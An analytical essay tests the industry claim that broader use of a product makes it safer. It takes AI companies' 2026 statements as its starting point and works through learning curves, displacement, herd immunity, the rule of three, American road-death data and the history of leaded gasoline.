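# Wider Product Use as a Safety Measure: What Industries Have Claimed and How to Test It

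## What companies mean when they say wider use makes a product safer

In June 2026 Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued that "broad access to AI can itself enhance safety". This is an adoption claim, meaning a claim that wider use of a product itself improves safety. Similar arguments are at least a century old. They appear in the history of leaded gasoline, chemical manufacturing, nuclear power, aviation, cigarettes and social media, and in some of those industries they held up.

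An adoption claim is narrower than general praise of a product. Ten months before the June 2026 claim, Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, also argued for broad access, but for "economic and civic reasons". Those reasons could be good even if AI injured more people every year, but such a rise would count against the June 2026 claim that access makes AI safer.

Much of the claim depends on the word "itself". In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", and compared AI with the car. They argued that cars became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and better roads. That is a reasonable sketch of what happened, but it was measures like seatbelts and traffic laws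 that protected people. More driving helped at most indirectly, by making the danger plain enough for someone to act. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, treated safety as a cause of wider use rather than a result, calling strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". Safety may well lead to wider use, and wider use may lead to safety, but evidence for one of these claims does not support the other.

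### Harm rate, total harm and the counterfactual

Lehane's June 2026 statement can be true only if having more users somehow reduces harm. Less harm can mean a lower harm rate, which is harm per unit of use, such as deaths per mile or incidents per million conversations. It can also mean less total harm, which is the harm rate multiplied by the amount of use.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 10 of every million conversations. At 100 million conversations a month, that makes 1,000 incidents. The company studies them and halves the rate, but use grows to 400 million conversations a month, so there are now 2,000 incidents a month. Because the rate halved, the company can truthfully report that its product has become twice as safe, even though a critic would be right to say that it does twice as much damage.

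Neither figure is conclusive, because some of those people would have come to harm anyway. They might have taken bad advice from a web forum, or asked nobody and ignored a symptom. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the product, or with a smaller or later release. For an adoption claim, the smaller or later release is usually the relevant comparison. Few people propose a world with no AI, and the open question is whether the next hundred million users add any safety beyond what the last hundred million added.

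### Five claims under one phrase

People who link wider use to safety may mean any of five things, and they often mean several at once.

One meaning is that people learn from a product's use how to make it safer. A city that opens a cycle path, for example, may notice that riders keep falling at the same kerb and lower it. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI models to users in order to learn from their use before stronger ones arrive. *How we think about safety and alignment* separates what OpenAI itself learns, such as how people misuse its models, from the time society gets to adapt, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This conclusion depends on OpenAI's stated premise that AI improves in a continuous series of steps, which would make today's system good practice for the next one. That practice may be worth little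 if AI improves in a sudden jump. OpenAI says that it used to expect such a jump, and that this was why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It still grants that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

The cycle path also shows a limit to learning from use that is not specific to AI. The city learns almost nothing from the hundredth fall at the same kerb, so learning justifies some use, but only sometimes the widest possible use. Wider use helps most with rare harms, because an injury that affects one user in a million will probably not show up among a thousand. Nuclear power and aviation are the historical cases for the learning claim, and in both, inspectors oversaw the people who were supposed to learn.

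A different claim is that use has shown no harm. A man who has burned painted wood in his stove for ten winters might say that nobody in the house has fallen ill. His remark describes the evidence so far, and its worth depends on whether anyone has looked for illness and whether illness has had time to appear. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, traces the corporate form of this argument to December 1953, when American cigarette executives met and decided to answer unwelcome findings by asking for more research. He reports that experts for Meta and YouTube made a similar argument in court in March 2026, saying the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Leaded gasoline is the main historical example of this claim.

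Another claim is that wider use of a product improves safety by replacing something more dangerous. Suppose a family that used to light candles in a power cut buys battery lamps. The lamps occasionally overheat, but candles start more fires, so the house is safer. This works only if the lamps have a lower harm rate and the family uses them instead of the candles. The second condition is about displacement, the share of a product's use that replaces something else rather than adding new use. Arguments for replacement often omit it. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* asserts that driverless cars are "far safer than human drivers". This compares harm rates but leaves open how many driverless trips replace trips with a human driver. The two historical cases for the replacement claim are driverless cars and low-tar cigarettes.

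Users may also protect people who do not use the product. One tenant's smoke alarm can wake the neighbours, so a flat without an alarm is safer when more of the flats around it have one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window", a limited time in which to give advanced AI to the people who defend computer systems before strong tools for attack become widely available. If a hospital's security staff find a flaw before attackers do, patients benefit even if they never use a chatbot. Unlike smoke alarms, however, the capabilities that help defenders can also help attackers, as OpenAI acknowledges. The protection claim, for which social media is the nearest historical case, therefore depends heavily on who the users are. Taken alone, it supports early access for defenders more directly than access for everybody.

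The fifth argument is that the industry governs itself well enough for growth to be safe. This is self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes and enforces its own rules. A swimming pool owner making this argument would write the pool rules, hire the lifeguards, and on that basis ask to admit twice as many swimmers. The historical example is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code of conduct. Strictly speaking, this is not an adoption claim, because the pool owner thinks only that his rules can cope with a crowd, not that a crowd makes the water safer. It belongs here because companies use it to reach the same practical conclusion, that sales may grow without outside control. Lehane has moved away from this argument. In September 2026 he wrote that the leading AI laboratories "largely set their own rules" on the gravest risks, and that the prospect of AI speeding up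 its own development calls for "more than voluntary commitments".

### Where the historical cases fit loosely

The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for gasoline, argued that supervised sale was safe and that the evidence should come from use, but it never said that lead made people safer. Some officials took a similar position. In the early 1920s, the director of a federal laboratory division advised against an investigation that might take a year, arguing that ordinary use should show whether there was a risk.

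Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical scientist, turned this attitude into a rule in 1925. Only hard facts about harm were to count, not conjecture. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that this led to a precedent-setting system of voluntary self-regulation by the lead industry. The gasoline case therefore combines the claim that use has shown no harm with the claim that the industry can regulate itself. It shares with a true adoption claim the idea that selling a product is a way to learn about its safety.

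When the latency, or time between exposure and visible harm, is long, sales can run decades ahead of the safety evidence they are meant to produce. This happened with leaded gasoline. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, quotes an April 1925 speech by the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who expected lead poisoning to develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". The systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* lists millions of premature deaths among the results.

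Kehoe's rule also put the burden of proof on critics, who had to produce evidence of harm before a government could restrict a product. Sellers therefore benefited while the evidence was thin. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to shift the burden in February 1972, when it proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the agency read the Clean Air Act as letting it take prudent measures without "irrefutable evidence of harm". The proposal's drafter had trouble finding scientists who would back it in public, and few published studies supported it at the time, which under Kehoe's rule would have been a reason not to restrict lead.

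The same choice comes up with AI. In its June 2026 newsletter *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, OpenAI asked for a well-funded federal body that would evaluate the most capable models but have no power to approve or block a release. It wrote that "developers should remain responsible for deployment decisions". If the body found a danger, it would have to persuade the developer to act.

Social media also fits its claim loosely. The companies presented connection as good for everyone, which is close to saying that users benefit non-users. But such a public good is not protection from injury, and the history of social media is mostly a test of whether a company's measure of use can substitute for a measure of welfare.

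### How AI companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how chatbot makers present safety to the public. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by market share, and dropped Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results from each site. The resulting 75 documents, collected by July 2025, were 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 items of guidance and research. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording makes a particular distribution of power seem normal. Two of the authors developed a set of codes and refined it in repeated trials, and one of them applied it to all the documents.

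They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but left it vague who would answer for a harm that had already happened. Google, for example, described companies as the front line against bad actors but also warned users against trusting a system's output too much. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google held that "self- and co-regulatory approaches" were the most effective practical way to deal with the great majority of AI problems, although it conceded that leaving certain contentious uses to companies alone would be undemocratic. All three described safety as a process that continues after release, with OpenAI writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

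Learning from use and self-governance are thus both prominent in the collection. De and colleagues do not report replacement of something worse as a theme. Unlike the cigarette makers, the companies did not rely on an absence of proven harm. They freely listed dangers, including biological weapons.

De and colleagues read much of this as a way of building authority. In their view, a company gains some leeway for failures by stressing how unpredictable its systems are, and it still sets the agenda when it invites outsiders to collaborate. This reading is plausible, but it is hard to see what wording would have counted against it, since a company that invited nobody would surely have been judged more harshly. OpenAI's remark about the laboratory may be both convenient for OpenAI and correct. De and colleagues call their work interpretive and say that it does not generalise. It covers public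 documents from three companies, not their internal practice, and it predates everything Lehane wrote in 2026. It is good evidence of what the companies were saying by mid-2025, but it did not examine whether wider use reduces harm.

### Why a profit motive does not settle the question

OpenAI openly acknowledges its interest in broad access. In its newsletter, it describes a "reinforcing flywheel" in which broad access creates scale, scale makes room for new lines of business, and the income pays for the computing power and research behind the next models, which then reach more people. A company in that position has a reason to say that access improves safety whether or not it is true, so its statement is very weak evidence for the claim.

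A company's claim that wider use makes its product safer can be true even if the company profits from that use. Smoke alarm makers earn money on every alarm, and the alarms still wake people up. Checking whether they do requires evidence from fires where people were asleep, and the maker's accounts are irrelevant.

Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about human extinction because it makes present harms look small and makes their companies look like the only ones able to control what they have built. His evidence includes the March 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models. He writes that none of the executives who signed it observed the moratorium, which is a fair reason to doubt their sincerity. But by his own account, a wish to avoid regulation led cigarette companies to play danger down and AI companies to play it up. Because the same motive can produce either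 kind of statement, it cannot show which is true, and the size of the risk from AI depends on the systems themselves.

A seller's motives suggest where to start checking its safety claims. A seller whose harm rate is falling while total harm rises has a strong reason to publish the rate. It has less reason to fund a study of what would have happened under a slower release, or to count injuries among people who are not its customers. Chatbot claims are also hard to check because an outsider needs to know how many conversations took place and how many went wrong to calculate a harm rate, and will usually have to ask the company for at least the first number.

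## When more use can lower total harm

An outsider who obtains both the harm rate and the amount of use can work out how total harm changes as a product spreads. If use doubles, total harm falls only if the rate drops by more than half. If use grows tenfold, the rate has to drop by more than nine-tenths. It is harder to explain why wider use would lower the rate that much, and the explanation differs for learning, replacement and the protection of non-users.

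### Learning from use

Engineers often describe learning with a power law, a curve on which every tenfold increase in experience cuts the rate by the same proportion:

r = r0 × C^(−b)

Here r is the harm rate, C is cumulative use since launch, r0 is the rate when C equals one, and b sets how fast people learn. *Power law (Duane) model*, in a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the same curve to machines under test and gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical industrial range for b. In its worked example, a system fails eight times in its first 800 hours and twice in the next 700, which gives a b of about 0.52.

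A hypothetical product has b = 0.3 and r0 = 10 harms per million uses, with C measured in millions of uses. Its harm rate halves from 5.0 per million uses after 10 million uses to 2.5 after 100 million. Cumulative harm, the rate summed over every use so far, is r0 × C^(1−b) / (1−b), which rises fivefold over the same range, from about 72 harms to 359. If the company learned much faster, with b = 0.6, the rate would fall by three-quarters over that range, but cumulative harm would still grow two and a half times.

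Cumulative harm can only go up, so a defender of the product could fairly ask whether extra early use lowers the eventual total. Suppose that 100 million uses will happen whatever the company does, and that it adds 10 million more at the start so that its engineers learn sooner. Later users get a safer product, but total harms still rise from about 359 to about 384. As long as the harm rate depends only on cumulative use, the extra uses always do more harm than their lessons prevent, however high b is. More use can lower total harm if the lessons carry over to something more dangerous, such as a later and stronger product, which is what OpenAI expects from iterative deployment.

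When use stays level, learning lowers the number of harms each year. At a steady 10 million uses a year, the invented product causes 72 harms in its first year and about 26 in its tenth. Growth in use counteracts this decline.

The curve also assumes that someone keeps fixing the product. NIST's *NHPP power law* states that engineers keep improving the system during the test, and that the failure rate stays constant once they stop. Suppose the invented product has reached 10 million uses and nobody fixes anything during the next 90 million. The rate stays at 5.0, and those 90 million uses cause about 451 harms instead of 287. Learning is therefore a good reason to release a product to a few people first and leave time for repairs before releasing it to many, but it is not by itself a reason for the larger release.

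### American road deaths

OpenAI's leaders, including Lehane, cite the car as a precedent for AI. Official American figures for motor vehicle deaths go back to 1900 and are published in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1931 | 216 | 31,963 | 14.79 |
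| 1941 | 334 | 38,142 | 11.43 |
| 1951 | 491 | 35,309 | 7.19 |
| 1961 | 737 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Between 1921 and 1966, traffic deaths per mile fell by 77%, but miles driven grew almost seventeenfold, so yearly deaths nearly quadrupled. Keeping yearly deaths level would have required a 94% cut in deaths per mile.

Cars did better from 1941 to 1961. Driving more than doubled, but deaths per mile fell by 57%, enough to reduce total deaths by about 5%. From 1961 to 1966, however, deaths per mile rose by 12%, even though Americans drove another 4.2 trillion miles in those five years and could have learned from that experience.

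The car industry preferred to report traffic deaths as a rate rather than a total. Streetsblog USA's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* (2015) summarises research by Itai Vardi of Boston University, who found that early newspaper accounts gave total deaths or told of single tragedies, while industry publications favoured deaths per mile. In 1924 a national safety conference convened by Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, adopted deaths per vehicle, the measure the car makers' trade association wanted. Federal agencies later took up deaths per mile, partly because it helped to show that their own programmes were working. In one update, an agency called 1992 "a very good year for traffic safety", though 39,250 people died that year. Vardi's point is about rhetoric, and the rate is still the right figure for judging whether a given trip has become safer,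 but it cannot show whether the spread of driving made the country safer.

Cumulative miles driven grew about 59-fold between 1921 and 1966, by a rough calculation from FHWA's mileage. If the whole fall in the rate came from experience on the road, which is the most favorable assumption for driving, b was about 0.36. That value is plausible because it is within NIST's range and close to the 0.4 that Minter gave for Britain in 1987, according to *Modelling Road Safety Trends and Predicting Road Fatalities in Australia* (Wang, Hensher and Ton, 1999).

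A curve drawn through two points always fits them, though, so a better test is how well it predicts later rates. Extended to 2024, this curve predicts about 2.6 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 84,000 deaths that year. The actual rate was 1.19, less than half the prediction. Ending the first period in 1961 brings the prediction closer, but only to 1.8. After the 1960s, the rate fell faster than one would expect from mileage alone.

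Regulation cannot explain the 77% fall in the death rate that came before the federal standards, although it fits the later decades well. CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the US public health agency, dates systematic safety work to the 1960s. Two laws passed in 1966 let the federal government set standards for vehicles and highways. Cars gained head rests, safety belts and steering wheels that absorb energy in a crash, and roads gained guardrails and poles that break away when a car hits them. By 1970 deaths were falling per mile and per head of population.

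In those earlier decades, too, rules and redesign accompanied car use. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* follows the historian Peter Norton in labelling the 1920s to the 1960s an era of "Control". PBS, the American public broadcaster, attributes the long decline to steadily better brakes, lights, steering and tyres, and to safety equipment and highway design. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give a broader list of probable reasons why deaths per kilometre fall as car use spreads in a country: safer roads and vehicles, more skilful drivers, more effective regulation, and congestion that slows city traffic and makes crashes less severe. Of these, only driver skill and congestion follow fairly directly from driving, since the others require someone to redesign a car, rebuild a road or enforce a law.

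Some researchers have nevertheless treated the fall as a kind of collective learning. Koornstra's *The evolution of mobility and road safety* (1992) fitted curves from mathematical learning theory to data from Japan, the United States, Britain and Germany. In this model, traffic growth eventually levels off while risk keeps falling, so yearly deaths must rise to a single peak and then decline, and the peak needs no special explanation.

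Brüde and Elvik (2015), in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, objected to earlier models of this sort because researchers had fitted them to data from both sides of the peak. A model fitted that way will reproduce the peak whatever caused it. Brüde and Elvik instead fitted trends for six countries using only the years before deaths peaked, then projected them forward. For the United States, the projection showed no peak. The American death rate fell by 1.9% a year from 1948 to 1972 and by 3.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. The decline also sped up in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway, but it slowed in Sweden and, slightly, in Denmark, which better policy alone does not easily explain. Brüde and Elvik think policy probably made a major contribution, but they doubt anyone can measure its exact share.

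Australia offers somewhat stronger evidence for law and design. Road deaths there rose to 3,798 in 1970 and had fallen to 1,764 by 1997, with far more vehicles on the road. New design rules took effect in January 1970, every state had made seat belts compulsory by 1973, and Victoria began random breath tests in 1976. In Wang and colleagues' model, deaths per vehicle fall by about 2.3% a year before 1970 and by nearly 6% a year afterwards. They chose the 1970 break themselves, so the model can't separate the effect of the new laws from that of anything else that changed around then. *Effectiveness of measures to reduce road fatality rates*, from the Australian government's transport research bureau (BITRE), found that seat belts, random breath tests and speed cameras could explain almost all the variation in the fatality rate.

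The best-known formula for how road deaths per vehicle fall as vehicles become more common gives little support to the claim that wider use lowers total harm. In 1949 R. J. Smeed published a rule based on 1938 data from 20 countries: deaths per vehicle equal 0.0003 × (vehicles per person)^(−2/3). Multiplying both sides by the number of vehicles shows that, for a fixed population, total deaths grow with the cube root of the number of vehicles, so doubling the number of vehicles raises deaths by about 26%. Later critics found that the constants differ from country to country, and one found no trace of the relation in British data from 1926 to 1985.

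Driving experience may well explain much of the fall in the American death rate before 1966, though nobody seems to have separated its effect from that of better cars and roads. Even if experience explains the entire fall, yearly deaths still rose nearly fourfold.

### Replacing something more harmful

A product can lower total harm from its first day on sale if people use it in place of something worse. Suppose an old product causes 10 harms per thousand uses and a new one causes 4, or 60% fewer. A thousand uses of the new product cause 4 harms, and replacing 400 uses of the old one prevents 4. The new product therefore lowers total harm only if more than 40% of its use replaces the old. For every thousand uses of the new product, total harm rises by 1 if 300 replace uses of the old product and falls by 1 if 500 do.

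Total harm falls when displacement, the share of the new product's use that replaces use of the old one, exceeds the new product's harm rate divided by the old product's. A product that is 95% less harmful needs displacement of just over 5%, which it will probably reach. A product that is 10% less harmful needs more than 90%, and a modest advertising campaign aimed at new customers could wipe out its benefit.

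This assumes that each new use replaces one old use of average danger, but careful people often switch first. If their use of the old product caused only 5 harms per thousand, displacement must exceed 80%, rather than 40%, for the new product to lower total harm. Some new use may also replace something safer, as when a commuter switches from the train to a car with improved brakes. Once every user of the old product has switched, all further growth is new use, which adds harm even if the new product's rate is low.

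### Protecting people who do not use the product

Vaccination is a case in which wide use really does make other people safer. Epidemiologists write R0 for the number of people whom one infected person would infect, on average, if nobody were immune. If a vaccine has made a share p of the population immune, and people mix at random, each case infects only R0 × (1 − p) others. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, which happens when p is greater than

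1 − 1/R0

For a disease with an R0 of 4, the threshold is 75%. For an R0 of 15 it is about 93%.

Wider vaccination keeps reducing harm past the herd immunity threshold. With an R0 of 4 and 80% of people immune, each case infects 0.8 others on average, and a single imported case leads to an average of about 5 cases, including itself. At 90% immunity, the average is fewer than 2. The people protected include newborns and others who cannot be vaccinated. Later users therefore add protection beyond what the first users provided, a benefit that was not established in the learning argument.

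The result depends on the product stopping one person from passing the danger to another. A vaccine that prevents symptoms but not transmission protects only the person who takes it, so it has no threshold of this kind. If a vaccine blocks transmission in only 90% of recipients, the coverage needed for an R0 of 4 rises from 75% to about 83%, and at 70% effectiveness even vaccinating everybody would not be enough. Side effects also increase with every dose, while the number of infections left to prevent shrinks. Anyone who makes the same claim for another product needs to show how its use protects non-users and how much of the danger to them it blocks.

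### How much a clean record can prove

All these calculations need a harm rate, and early in a product's life the count of known harms may be zero. Zero cases do not mean a zero rate. If each use carries a probability p of harm, and uses are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still fits the record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

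(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 250 people have used a product and none has fallen ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, only about one in twenty groups of 250 users would have no cases, but at 0.5%, more than a quarter would have none. Among 100 million users, 1.2% would mean 1.2 million cases, and 0.5% would still mean 500,000.

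In the 1990s, as keyhole surgery was spreading, some surgical teams reported no deaths or complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of appendix and gall bladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. Eypasch judged it premature, perhaps irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series.

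The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the real rate, which may be far lower or zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that regulators call for the rule but that it can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. A critic would misuse the rule by claiming that 1.2% of users will fall ill, just as badly as a seller would by claiming that none will.

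Wide use makes rare harms easier to study because it gives a larger sample. Ruling out a harm that affects one user in a million takes about three million uses without a case, more than any laboratory trial is likely to include. For the same reason, a driverless car must cover many miles before anyone can show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

But the value of a large n depends on how well researchers searched for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If doctors recognise only one case in ten, the ceiling becomes 30/n, so 250 people without a known case are still consistent with a rate of 12%. When harm takes years to appear, even a million uses without a known case in the first year are almost no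 evidence of safety.

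## Leaded gasoline: selling while waiting for proof of harm

By 1925, the sellers of leaded gasoline had sold about 300 million gallons in 27 months, and nobody had confirmed a case of lead poisoning in a motorist or a passer-by. The only known victims were workers who had made or mixed the concentrated additive.

### A cheap cure for engine knock

An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the pistons squeeze the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark. With the ordinary gasoline of the time, harder squeezing made the mixture burn too abruptly, causing a knock that alarmed drivers and could damage the motor. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors (GM), described the problem in a speech printed in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). He said that cars used only about 5% of the energy in their gasoline, and that engines with higher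 compression could be at least 50% more efficient. His laboratory had stopped the knock with about 3% iodine or 2% aniline. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped it at about one-thirteenth of 1%.

Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005) dates that discovery to 9 December 1921. Treating a gallon of gasoline cost a penny, and Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated that GM could make about $36 million a year from it. The fuel went on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl" gasoline, a name that did not mention lead. The Surgeon General, head of the US Public Health Service, had already asked whether the makers had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that they had given it "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken".

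Workers began to die in 1923. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe deaths at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey, and then at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey. Five of the laboratory's 49 workers died over five days in October 1924, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. By May 1925, a labour campaigner had counted 11 dead and 149 poisoned across the industry.

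The companies replied that motorists' exposure differed from factory workers' because gasoline diluted the compound more than a thousandfold. They cited a federal Bureau of Mines study of animals exposed to exhaust, which had reported no sign of danger the day after the fifth worker died. GM had paid for the study, and the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, the right to approve the findings before publication. The design was also weak. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning at work, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up, as it might in a street.

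### The conference of 20 May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought together more than 100 people from industry, labour, medicine and government. He told them at the start that no federal law gave his service authority over the interstate shipment of tetraethyl lead, even if it turned out to injure the public.

Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, complained that engineers would not let "a little thing like industrial poisoning" hold up a great industrial advance. Hamilton accepted that a company might manage the danger inside its own plant but doubted that anyone could do so for "the whole country".

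The critics had long medical experience of lead but, as Nriagu notes, little scientific evidence that this fuel harmed the public. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from studies they had sponsored. Many public health officials therefore opposed a ban. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that the statistics of large cities gave a health commissioner no justification for stopping sales. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of use "should have sufficed to bring out some mishaps and poisonings".

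Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week earlier he had written privately that he could agree with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Whatever his motive, his public argument was poor, because twenty-seven months is a short time for a poison that accumulates and no one had been examining the public for its effects. Haven Emerson of Columbia University pointed out at the conference that a count of deaths would also miss people whom lead had disabled but not killed.

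The meeting lasted less than a day. Its participants asked Cumming to appoint seven independent experts and to pay for their investigation entirely with public funds.

### What the committee tested and what it could have missed

The conference wanted an answer by January 1926, which left the committee no time to follow a new group, so it chose men who had already worked with leaded gasoline. In October and November 1925, government doctors examined 252 men, most of them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some firms had used the fuel since 1923. The US Public Health Service published the results in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). One of the most sensitive tests was for stippling, dark specks in red blood cells that can be a sign that a person has absorbed lead.

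| Men examined | Number | Share with definite stippling |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 | about 12% |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | about 12% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | about 24% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 | about 46% |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 | over 90% |

The study was carefully designed. Each man received a random number, and only the doctor who took his work history knew whether he had used leaded fuel. The other doctors and the laboratory staff worked blind. The study included the men from the lead-dust plants to test whether the examination could detect lead poisoning, and it found 14 cases among them.

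The doctors found no definite case of lead poisoning among the 134 men who used leaded gasoline in their vehicles or handled it. They were worried about one man, who filled 50 to 70 tanks a night in a garage with almost no ventilation and probably had the heaviest exposure in the study. He had been drowsy for months, his arm muscles twitched, and his field of vision had narrowed after a hose drenched him in fuel. They saw no evidence that lead was responsible, and he recovered well enough to drive a truck.

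The study did find that garage workers were absorbing lead. Those who used leaded gasoline had more stippling and more faecal lead than those who did not, and the most exposed had the most faecal lead. The comparison group had only 21 men, so chance could explain some of the difference in stippling, but the committee thought leaded fuel had probably contributed. It concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that it was properly regulated.

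That conclusion covered a narrow range of people and harms. The study examined only employed men, so it missed children and anyone who had already left his job because of illness. Half of the exposed men had used the fuel for less than about two years. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 134 men does not rule out a poisoning rate of 2%. The doctors looked for signs of classic lead poisoning, such as anaemia and weak wrists. They also asked about memory, but they had no test that could detect a small loss of mental ability.

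The study's most serious limitation was probably the low sales of leaded fuel, which never made up more than 5% of the gasoline sold in either city. The study therefore could not show what would happen once nearly every car burned leaded fuel. It also compared two groups of drivers who breathed the same air, which would have made a citywide rise in lead hard to detect. One committee member, Reid Hunt, estimated that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Kovarik traces this figure to an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. By the 1960s, city air contained more than 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, at least fifty times Hunt's estimate.

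The committee members knew their evidence was limited. They warned that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Cumming to ask Congress for the money to continue it.

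A second conference adopted the report unanimously in January 1926, and sales resumed that June. The Public Health Service drafted rules for the states, including a ceiling of about 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Ethyl quickly agreed to the ceiling, which removed the pressure to make it law. The draft rules also called for regular medical examinations of at least 40 men who mixed the additive into gasoline, but included no such monitoring for people who lived beside busy roads.

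The government never carried out the follow-up research. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's scientific consultant, argued that the committee had found no immediate danger, so further studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned". The Public Health Service accepted this, and for about four decades the companies that sold the additive paid for nearly all the research on its safety.

### Kehoe's position, step by step

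Kehoe was a young physiologist in Cincinnati when GM hired him in 1924 to investigate the poisonings at Dayton. He later became Ethyl's medical director while running a university laboratory that the industry had built. His position had four parts, which he developed over several decades.

He began with the demand for proof he made at the 1925 conference, where he said that such an important material should not be discarded "on the basis of opinion".

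He then argued that lead in the body was natural. He said people had always taken it in with food and water, and that they excreted about as much as they absorbed. He believed it did adults no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. If he was right, finding lead in someone who lived near traffic would not by itself prove harm.

Kehoe's first evidence for this came from the Dayton plant, where he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men in other jobs and found lead in both groups. Critics at the conference objected that the second group had probably breathed the fumes too. Needleman and Gee report that Kehoe eventually accepted this objection and went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City, where he again found lead in people's food and excreta. The village was a better comparison than the factory, but the findings there showed only that lead was widespread.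 People far from any road can take in lead from other sources, such as glazed pots, and a common exposure may still be harmful.

The third part was control of the data. Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak state in *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use* that their laboratory had studied leaded gasoline since 1924 and had reported its results to Ethyl. Kehoe once described the laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safe standards for lead. Because industry funded the work, the people best placed to find the proof Kehoe demanded worked for the companies that stood to lose from it, though industry funding does not in itself make a measurement wrong.

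Finally, Kehoe promised that the distribution of leaded gasoline would end "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. He did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and nobody could have enforced the promise in court. Nriagu cites the historian Alan Loeb, who observed that Ethyl did well whichever way the facts turned out. If the lead was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the injuries during the long wait for proof.

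Kehoe nevertheless had a reasonable case in 1926. The gain in engine efficiency was real, and government geologists expected oil to run short. Lead was already present in people who had never handled the fuel, including staff at the Public Health Service's own laboratory. A publicly funded study with blinded examiners had found no clear case of illness among the most exposed users. Henderson wanted the opposite rule, which would keep such substances out of general use until someone proved them harmless, but no study can rule out every possible harm. J. F. Cole, defending leaded gasoline in 1975, complained with some justice that critics who demanded proof of safety never defined "proof".

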